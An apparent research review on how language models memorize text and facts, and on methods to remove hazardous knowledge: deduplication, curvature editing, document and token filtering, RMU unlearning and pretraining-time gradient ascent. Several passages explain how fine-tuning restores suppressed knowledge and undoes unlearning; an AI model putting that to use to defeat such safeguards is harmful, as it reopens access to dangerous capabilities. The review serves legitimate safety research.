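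In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng, Raffel and colleagues (2022) took general-knowledge questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

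A thousand times as many documents roughly doubled accuracy, while ten times as many copies made models recite text about a thousand times as often. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that removing copies should reduce a model's memory of facts much less steeply than its memory of exact wording.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, because people who could see the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents from C4, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. For questions that originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on all of C4. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents.

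The counts are rough. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The study shows that models need many documents to learn a fact reliably. Because it counts a copied page the same as an independent one, it doesn't show whether 100 copies of one page would do as well as 100 different pages.

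### Ten copies or ten paraphrases

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, compared the effects of exact copies and paraphrases. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, and continued the training while adding passages about invented people and places. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, at intervals of 100 training steps. Others appeared in ten different wordings, and a third group appeared only once. The researchers then tracked the probability the model gave to key phrases in sentences from each passage, in paraphrases of those sentences, and in new sentences that combined several of the passage's facts.

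Each time the model read a passage, the probability jumped and then declined. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases on all three kinds of test, but the model also tended to forget the copies faster. By the end, at step 2,000, copies and paraphrases had produced about the same improvement. The main difference was that the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the original ones after reading paraphrases, but did better on the original wording after reading copies.

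Chang and colleagues suggest that slower forgetting helps explain why deduplication improves models, but the evidence is mixed. They fitted a rate of forgetting, where a higher number means faster loss. On reworded sentences, the rate was 0.24 for copies and 0.20 for paraphrases early in training, but 0.21 for both in the most fully trained version. On sentences that combined facts, that version forgot the paraphrases faster, at 0.19 compared with 0.16. Deduplication also reduces ten copies to one rather than replacing them with ten paraphrases, so it corresponds to the condition where the model reads the passage once and the gain then fades.

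Chang and colleagues argue that this fading can keep a model from learning rare facts, however long training lasts, because the model loses the whole gain from one mention before it sees the next. Suppose a gain takes 20,000 steps to disappear. In a training run of 500,000 steps, a page with 100 copies comes up about every 5,000 steps, so the model can learn its details. If only one copy is left after duplicates are removed, the page comes up once. The actual time a gain takes to disappear is uncertain and depends on the batch size. Chang and colleagues found that the model forgot sooner with much smaller batches.

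Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments with invented events also suggest that repeating the same text is a poor way to teach facts. The models learned least from structured lists, even though they memorized them almost perfectly. When invented documents made up half or more of the training text, rather than 5%, the models seemed to memorize the wording without first going through a period in which they also got better at predicting related documents. Some of the repetition that deduplication removes may therefore teach a model little except wording.

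### Near-copies that deduplication misses

Deduplication rarely reduces a passage to a single appearance, because many near-copies differ too much for the software to match. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies add to memorization. They put invented 100-token passages into the training data of four small models, along with altered versions, and tested how easily they could tell from a model's output probabilities that it had trained on the original passage. They expressed the effect of an altered version as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy:

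- With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, an altered version counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy.
- With 50 replaced, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19.
- With one random token inserted after every 20, it counted for 0.83 in the one model they tested this way.

Neither of Lee and colleagues' methods would catch most of these. If 10 tokens in 100 change at random, the chance that any 50 in a row stay the same is under 1%. If a tenth of the words in a document change at random, about 59% of its five-word runs survive, which gives a similarity of about 0.42. The software would detect fewer than 1 in 10,000 such pairs.

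Near-copies are also very common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training collection whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 versions that differed by up to about 10% and more than 20,000 that differed by up to about half. If the effects add up, the 3,000 closest versions alone have the same effect as at least 1,800 exact copies, so deleting every exact copy would remove less than half of the total effect.

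Shared meaning added little in these experiments. Replacing tokens with words that made sense in context led to only slightly more memorization than replacing them with random ones. This doesn't conflict with the finding that models learn facts from paraphrases, because Shilov and colleagues tested memory for a specific passage, not for the facts in it. The effect of shared meaning may also depend on the size of the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents that say the same thing in different words, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. What counts as a duplicate may therefore depend on the model.

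A search for exact matches can also mislead in the other direction. As the title of *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* suggests, a model may be able to complete a dangerous passage even after a developer has confirmed that the passage no longer appears in the training data.

### Rare procedural details

None of these studies tested dangerous procedures, so what follows is inference. Deduplication should reduce a model's recall of a procedural detail most when the detail comes from one obscure document that many websites have copied in full. The model would then train on it once instead of a hundred times, and the research on rare facts suggests that it would often fail to learn it. Deduplication should have almost no effect on details that many people have described independently, or that appear in quotations of under 50 tokens or in heavily edited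 copies.

This protection is weaker in larger models. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily with each multiplication of model size, so a large model may learn a detail that is too rare for a small one to learn.

Unlike data filtering, deduplication does not select text by subject, so it would also make a model less likely to learn rare medical doses. This could make the model less honest as well as less knowledgeable, since there is some evidence that models fabricate less when selected facts are deliberately repeated in their training data.

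Developers could remove more by matching documents on meaning instead of wording. The mosaic-memory study calls for methods that look for similarity and not just exact matches, but Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, notes that stricter filtering could also remove valuable training data. In the bread example, software that treated the 100 white recipes as duplicates would cut the number of times the model reads "230 °C" from 100 to one. Matching on meaning would come much closer to removing facts than ordinary deduplication does, including the best-supported ones.

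## Do recitation, facts and reasoning depend on the same weights?

Removing details from a model may make it less accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner may have to memorize rare examples to be accurate, including some that turn out to be useless. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign a label to each input:

1. Data fall into many groups of similar examples, and most of the groups are rare. In a collection of bird photographs, a few species appear constantly and many appear once or twice.
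2. For many groups, a learner can't work out the right label from the other groups. It has to see at least one example.
3. A training set contains many examples that are the only one from their group.
4. Some of these groups will come up again when people use the model, so memorizing the single example improves accuracy. Others are so rare that memorizing it is pointless.
5. The learner can't tell from a single example which sort of group it belongs to.

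The learner therefore has to memorize both sorts to get close to the best possible accuracy. Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model gets it right after training on that example but probably wouldn't have without it.

A learner that doesn't memorize can be much less accurate. Suppose the data come from 50,000 groups, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent as the first, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one from their group. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner is wrong about 15% of the time, and one that fails to fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

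Similarly, a model that has read one recipe for an unusual loaf can't tell whether the odd oven temperature is a misprint or correct for a loaf that other people will ask about. If the model could work out the temperature from general principles, the second premise would fail and it would have no need to memorize. The argument also gives no reason for a model to recite whole passages, because it concerns memorizing labels, which are more like facts than wording. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to tasks that combine several rare items.

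Even if memorization is useful, a model might store details in different weights from the ones it reasons with. Someone could then remove the details and leave the reasoning intact.

### Why memorization looks flat on average

Merullo and colleagues looked for such a separation in the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance d in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cd². If c is close to zero, the direction is flat, and the weights can move a long way along it with little effect on the loss.

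Earlier researchers found that the loss on a single memorized passage has high curvature. Reciting the passage requires precise weights, so a small change to them spoils the recitation. When the loss is averaged over many passages, memorization is instead associated with low curvature.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 passages, including the saddle recipe. One direction in the weights matters only for reciting that recipe. Its curvature is 50 for the recipe and 0 for every other passage, so its average curvature is 0.05. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. The recipe direction has 50 times the grammar direction's curvature on the recipe itself, but only one-twentieth of its curvature on average.

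Low average curvature therefore identifies weights that matter to few passages. Those weights could equally hold a memorized sentence, a rare fact or a specialized skill.

### How the edit works

Merullo and colleagues used this to edit OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix (a table of weights) they planned to edit, they recorded the numbers going in and the gradients at the output, which measure how much a change there would affect the loss.
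2. They split each matrix into components. Each component reads one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output. Its curvature is roughly the average squared input in the first direction times the average squared gradient in the second. This approximation is known as K-FAC.
3. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

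The researchers edited two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The calculation doesn't require a list of passages to forget, although they used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could complete historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings. The table compares their edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, uses a list of passages to forget to learn which weights to remove. Singular-value truncation keeps the largest components of a matrix without measuring curvature.

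| | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet | Singular-value truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Quotations completed | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet worked much less well on quotations outside its list. The curvature edit generalized better, but singular-value truncation did almost as well, so the 7B results give little evidence that curvature itself explains the improvement. The evidence is stronger for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, where quotation recall fell from 98.5% to 27.7% with the curvature edit and to 39.6% with truncation. All the edits also raised perplexity on other text, by about a fifth in the larger model.

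### Facts and arithmetic suffer more than logic

Individual tests show how unevenly the edit affected the 7B model:

| Task | Share of score kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article supplied: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA without one: 78.0% to 64.8% |
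| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

Accuracy fell most on the rarest facts. The model's ability to name a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while its ability to name a country's largest city hardly changed. The ranking by rarity is approximate, because it comes from measurements on an earlier OLMo model that only roughly track how often facts appear. Still, the pattern fits the curvature explanation, since few passages would use the weights for a rare fact.

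In one word problem that the edited model got wrong, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly gave 260, but the edited one gave 220. Editing also lowered the model's score on counting objects from 62.4% to 39.6%.

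It is less clear that the edit improved logic. In an example that Merullo and colleagues present as an improvement, the edited model makes the same mistake as the original, evaluating "False or not (True)" as true, but still reaches the right final answer. Average accuracy across 27 difficult reasoning tasks fell from 49.9% to 47.5%, with the largest losses in counting and arithmetic.

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the researchers' employer, compares this to how people rely on memorized multiplication tables. The paper leaves open another possibility, that the deleted components did precise calculations instead of storing memories.

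### What this means for procedures

Procedures depend on both stored values and arithmetic. An edited model might correctly explain why dough rises but give the wrong oven temperature, or make a mistake scaling the recipe from two loaves to thirty. The sheep problem suggests that such an error could come at the end of an otherwise sound explanation.

Small losses could also add up. If each of twelve quantities in a procedure had an independent 80% chance of surviving the edit, all twelve would survive only about 7% of the time. This estimate is rough, because a model that keeps 80% of its benchmark score does not necessarily have an 80% chance of keeping each fact. The chance might be lower for quantities from an obscure procedure and higher for widely published ones.

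Merullo and colleagues did not test hazardous knowledge. The closest results are from MMLU-Pro, a set of academic and professional questions on which guessing scores about 10%. After the edit, accuracy fell from 47.8% to 45.3% in biology, from 16.3% to 12.0% in chemistry and from 34.5% to 30.1% in health. These changes don't suggest that the edit removes dangerous details while keeping useful ones. The chemistry score was too close to guessing to reveal much, and its fall may partly reflect worse arithmetic.

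The edit also came after ordinary training had stored the details. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed them permanently, and they expect that memorized text could resurface after further training. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and says it can be heavy-handed.

### Evidence from other models

No independent group appears to have published a replication. A project called *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* set out to repeat the edit on the smaller OLMo-2 model, but its page lists only the results expected based on the original paper.

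Merullo and colleagues did find a similar separation in an image classifier. They trained it with random labels on 10% of the photographs, and it could fit those labels only by memorizing them. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% of those photographs, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This improvement is consistent with Feldman's theory. When a mislabelled photograph resembles many correctly labelled ones, the model can infer the right label from the others, and memorizing the wrong one can lower its accuracy on new photographs.

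Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a different family of language models, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They compared memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with those that appeared five times or fewer. Updates from other training text tended to undo memorization of the frequent passages, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain them. For the rare passages, updates from other text pointed in almost unrelated directions and did little damage.

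This helps explain how a model can remember something it has read only a few times, and it fits the idea that some memories depend on weights the model uses for little else. Changing a small set of influential weights also removed memorization from the finished models. Most of these weights were in the lower layers, whereas Merullo and colleagues edited upper layers of OLMo-2, so the locations differ between the two studies. The Pythia study also used only 32 passages in each group.

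The models began memorizing passages before they had mastered general language. By step 10,000, when a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's score on a grammar test first levelled off, the model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would eventually memorize. Stopping training early would therefore be a poor way to keep the grammar and avoid the memorization.

Interference may also help explain why larger models learn more rare details. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) attributes larger models' better retention of rare tasks to less interference from other learning.

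In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) confined new training to low-curvature directions so that a model could learn mathematics or forget chosen material with less damage to its general abilities. Their method balanced forgetting against retention better than the alternatives they tested. This supports the view that general abilities depend less on low-curvature directions, but it doesn't show whether those directions hold memorized text. If they hold rare facts, new training there might overwrite some of those facts.

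### Separating memory during training

Editing a finished model may always do some damage. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times, then tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for reciting those 100. This harmed the models' general ability more than removing memorized strings of random tokens did. They also proved, for a simplified network, that ordinary training is biased toward memorizing natural text by reusing general-purpose features.

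Ghosal and colleagues found that a model got worse when repeated text could change only one set of neurons (the memory neurons) and all other text could change only another (the general neurons), because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memory neurons then caused more damage, because the rest of the model had come to depend on them during training.

Their own method, memorization sinks, works as follows:

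1. The developers divide the neurons in part of each layer into a shared group (70% in the first experiment) and a pool of sinks (30%).
2. Each passage gets an identification number, which determines which sinks are active when the model trains on it. Every copy of a passage activates the same sinks.
3. All passages train the shared neurons, but each sink trains only on the passages that activate it.
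4. After training, the developers remove all the sinks.

The shared neurons tend to lose what they learn about one passage as they train on others. The sinks are active less often, so they keep more of what they learn. Once the sinks can predict the passage, training on it produces smaller updates, and the shared neurons are less likely to memorize it again. General patterns appear in many passages, so the shared neurons keep learning them.

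Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text and repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models did about as well on new stories as with ordinary training, and better than with deduplication. But up to half of the gap remained, so the shared neurons had still memorized a good deal of the repeated stories.

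The method also depends on giving copies of a passage the same identification number. It still worked when 10% of repeated passages had wrong numbers, but much less well at 50%. Differently worded recipes would have different numbers, so the shared neurons could still learn 230 °C from them, as a model trained with the goldfish loss can. Ghosal and colleagues suggest numbering text by topic instead, which might isolate a whole subject, but their experiments covered only verbatim memorization.

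Other designs store facts separately. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a main model with a bank of extra weights, parts of which are active only for text on particular subjects. The most specialized parts receive few updates from unrelated text, which protects rare knowledge from being overwritten.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design called Engram in a 27-billion-parameter model. Engram uses the last few tokens to look up stored numbers in a large table, and the rest of the model controls how much they are used. When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept 29% of its score on TriviaQA and at most 44% on other factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They caution that the model had never trained without the table, so some of the loss may come from the sudden change. The sudden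 change alone wouldn't explain why factual recall fell so much further than reading comprehension.

Adding the table also improved reasoning. Engram scored 5.0 points higher than an equally large model that used the same amount of compute on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 3.4 points higher on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. Cheng and colleagues found that with the table, the early layers no longer had to reconstruct familiar names and phrases, which left more of the network for reasoning. Facts and reasoning may therefore compete for the same weights in an ordinary model, even though training can partly separate them.

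## How well do methods aimed at hazardous knowledge remove it?

The objectives covered so far treat every subject alike, so they would make a model lose harmless details along with dangerous ones. Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous subjects directly, either by filtering the training data or by altering a finished model (unlearning). Filtering has worked better. In the largest open experiment, models trained without hazardous biology did no better than guessing on the harder of two tests, with no measurable loss of general ability. Unlearning can lower scores as much, but the effect tends not to last. Most of this evidence comes from quizzes, which measure something narrower than the ability to carry out a dangerous procedure.

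### What a quiz score measures

The current release of WMDP has 3,668 questions, down from 4,157 in the first. *ICCU* (2026) gives the breakdown as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

Li and colleagues also used 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous ones. A 7-billion-parameter model had similar accuracy on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy, but it comes from a single model and applies only to questions in the same format.

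The multiple-choice format is a problem because a model can often work out the answer from the options. Suppose a question asks how hot the oven should be for a white loaf, with the options 23 °C, 90 °C, 230 °C and 900 °C. A model that has never read a bread recipe could choose correctly if it knew roughly how hot ovens get. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They trained their own unfiltered model until it reached about 50%, so on the full benchmark it scored only slightly higher than that rule.

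They therefore used two harder versions. The first has 868 multiple-choice questions and leaves out those that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 fill-in (cloze) questions, whose prompts contain no options. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, corrects for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options, which removes many shortcuts, but it still doesn't have to produce the answer.

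WMDP tests one piece of factual knowledge at a time, but a procedure depends on many details together. O'Brien and colleagues note that real capability may also require interpreting images and using software tools. They mention tests that better reflect this capability, such as difficult questions with images and red-teaming, in which people act as malicious users. The virology troubleshooting test cited in the International AI Safety Report 2025 is also closer to laboratory work, because it covers what to do when an experiment goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues used none of these tests on their filtered models.

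### Filtering whole documents

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* works in up to three steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on biology related to the WMDP questions and lists their key terms.
2. Software searches every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contain too few of them to matter and go straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it judges to be about the hazardous subject.

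O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter did not use the classifier and discarded every document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. Their weak filter used the classifier in the final stage only, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

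The filtered models scored at about chance on the fill-in questions. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the harder multiple-choice questions, but a method called circuit breaking lowered those scores more. Circuit breaking trains a small set of added weights on a finished model, so that hazardous text no longer produces the internal states it used to, while harmless text still does. It also resisted some adversarial prompts better than filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall protection by combining the two methods, partly because filtered models can still use hazardous information that a user supplies.

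Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on general knowledge outside biology, everyday physical reasoning or reading comprehension. The researchers warn that removing so much text could still affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier used for this filtering catches 98% of the documents it should, but only 44% of the documents it flags belong to the target subject.

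The clearest advantage of filtering was durability. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text related to the hazardous subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise their hazard scores, but it quickly undid the effects of circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to do a little could probably do more. They think the harder part might be obtaining suitable text, since WMDP and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That seems plausible for closely guarded information, but less so for knowledge scattered across published papers.

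The researchers also added false documents about the hazardous subject to the training data, expecting this to lower the scores further, but it often raised them. False documents shouldn't teach a model correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions. If they are right, part of a WMDP score reflects familiarity with a field's language, and a model could gain or lose several points without any change in its dangerous knowledge.

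Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, than on tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. By O'Brien and colleagues' reasoning, filtering should work well on procedural details, because few documents contain them. But a large model might learn a detail from the few documents that the filter misses.

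Results from models trained on protein sequences instead of text are mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of pretraining data made models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes filtered knowledge that was easy to restore or had never fully disappeared.

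### Leaving chosen tokens out of the loss

Document filtering changes the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead changed the objective by leaving tokens out of the loss according to their subject. This uses the same formula as the goldfish loss, but a classifier rather than a hash picks which tokens to leave out.

Suppose developers wanted a model that knew nothing about baking, and a travel article included the saddle recipe. They would have to keep or discard the whole article if they filtered by document, but if they filtered by token, they could leave "prove", "bake" and "230" out of the loss and still train on the description of the village.

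Rathi and Radford tested two versions, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context for later ones. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Removal makes the text harder to follow but was more effective.

The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, a closely related subject. They first labeled tokens that strongly activated medical features in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into features that people can describe. They then trained a classifier to imitate these labels, because it needed much less compute to label all the training data. The classifier disagreed with the original labels about 11% of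 the time.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The gap grew with model size. Rathi and Radford report that in models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering.

The factor of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. If training data grows in step with model size, computation grows roughly with the square of the size, so a factor of 30 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters and a factor of 7,000 to one with about 22 million. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million, so the larger factor seems to rely on extending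 the trend to smaller models. It is safer to read it as "thousands" than as a precise measurement.

Loss on medical text is also a slightly unfair test, because token filtering acts directly on that loss. Rathi and Radford therefore gave the 1.8-billion-parameter models medical exams. All the filtered models scored near chance on two of the exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

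The models also answered ordinary health questions in their own words, and another model graded the answers. With token filtering, answers were correct far less often, by a factor the paper gives as ten in one place and up to twenty in another. Document filtering had a milder effect. This test is closer to real use than the exams are, and the two kinds of filtering differed more on it.

A model trained on filtered data may know too little about a subject to recognize and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer others. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model with document filtering refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. All the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another,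 so none would be much good at making finer distinctions when refusing.

In tests with randomly flipped labels, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by filtering more aggressively. This also removes more harmless text, but a large enough model can learn harmless subjects from what remains.

### Unlearning a finished model

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, along with WMDP. It starts with a trained model and minimizes a loss with two parts:

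L = E‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h is the model's internal state for a token at one chosen layer, and h₀ is that state before unlearning. The first part pushes the states of tokens from hazardous documents, x_f, toward a fixed random direction u, scaled up by c, so that later layers can't extract useful information from them. The second part penalizes any change in the states of tokens from ordinary text, x_r. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts. Training changes only three layers.

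| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% to 31.2% | 44.0% to 28.2% | 58.1% to 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% to 30.7% | 49.7% to 29.0% | 72.6% to 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% to 34.0% | 52.0% to 30.8% | 68.2% to 67.1% |

The hazard scores fell most of the way to 25%, while general knowledge barely changed. The main side effect, which the MMLU average doesn't show, was a sharp drop in scores on virology and computer security, even though the MMLU questions on these subjects are introductory. College biology scores held up. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

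It's unclear whether RMU removes hazardous knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states could recover the answers only slightly better than chance, which suggests removal. But Li and colleagues suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it erases it, because it changes only three layers. Later work supports their doubt, since suppressed knowledge often returns after a little further training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), however, describes a hardened form of unlearning that loses less of its effect under such training.

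A near-chance WMDP score doesn't show that a method has removed hazardous knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal states while it is running but leaves its weights unchanged, so all the knowledge is still in them. On Zephyr-7B, this method lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, which is near chance and slightly below the score RMU reached, and lowered MMLU only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

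*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU. It also cautions that a low WMDP score alone is not good evidence of selective forgetting, because general damage to the model can also lower the score.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. It trains the model to produce hazardous answers only after a special marker, which the developer's software controls, and to refuse otherwise. Only approved researchers could then use the knowledge. This might suit a company that runs the model on its own computers, but it would protect a downloadable model much less, because whoever downloads the model also controls the software.

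### Working against a subject during pretraining

Filtering removes text about a subject but doesn't train the model to be bad at it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did both. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models on the rest. After every 50 training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, changing the weights to make the medical text less probable.

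The table compares four approaches in models with about a billion parameters. A positive loss means the model did worse than an unfiltered one. The last column shows how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level on medical papers.

| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on biology questions | Loss on medical questions | Medical text to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
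| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

RMU's advantage over filtering alone was short-lived, as the last column shows, although RMU looks like the most effective method in the fourth column. Gradient ascent during pretraining had a similar immediate effect that lasted about 14 times as long. The advantage of gradient ascent over filtering also grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters to a factor of 20 at 1 billion.

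Glarou and Jaggi are careful about how much protection this offers. The 2.09 million tokens are only 0.010% of the pretraining text, and every method in the table eventually failed. They trained each model only once, and in the longest tests token filtering caught up with gradient ascent on medical questions. Token filtering also looks much weaker here than in Rathi and Radford's earlier study. Their ratios imply that token removal at 1.8 billion parameters lasted nearly 9 times as long as document filtering, compared with about 2 times here. The two studies used models of different sizes and filters with different settings, so it's hard to know how much to rely on either ratio.

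Shilov and colleagues used another method, which resembles the memorization sinks of Ghosal and colleagues but sorts text by subject. They reserved some of the network's weights for the unwanted subject and used a classifier to label the training text. Text confidently labelled as belonging to the subject updated only the reserved weights. Text confidently labelled as harmless trained the other weights with the reserved ones switched off, and text with an uncertain label trained all the weights. After training, they deleted the reserved weights.

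This design is meant to tolerate labelling errors. Unwanted text mislabelled as "uncertain" tends to change mainly the reserved weights, because these already handle the subject. This held in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. When the classifier missed even a little of the Spanish, document filtering quickly lost its effect, while this method declined more slowly.

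They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, the model knew less biology than one trained on filtered documents, though training took about 6% more computation. It needed 92 million tokens of further training to regain its biology knowledge, compared with 13 million after RMU. Strict document filtering also reached 92 million, so the removal was equally durable, and the method's advantage was that the model kept more knowledge of other subjects.

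### What developers report

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, is one of the few results from a company that builds leading models. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, while useful abilities held steady. This appears to mean that the margin above guessing shrank by a third. For example, if guessing scored 25% and the unfiltered model 55%, the filtered model would score 45%. The effect is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models scored near chance on fill-in questions, but the two studies used different tests and probably removed different amounts of text.

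Rathi and Radford say that most leading companies include basic filtering in their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI and Google and the paper on Meta's Llama 3. Shilov and colleagues also list Anthropic. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content said precisely what they had removed, how much they had removed or how they had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company's filter resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance* or a short list of banned words.

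The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more recent and more specific, but describes less ambitious filtering. It lists the removal of duplicates (to reduce memorization), sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and sensitive personal data. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs.

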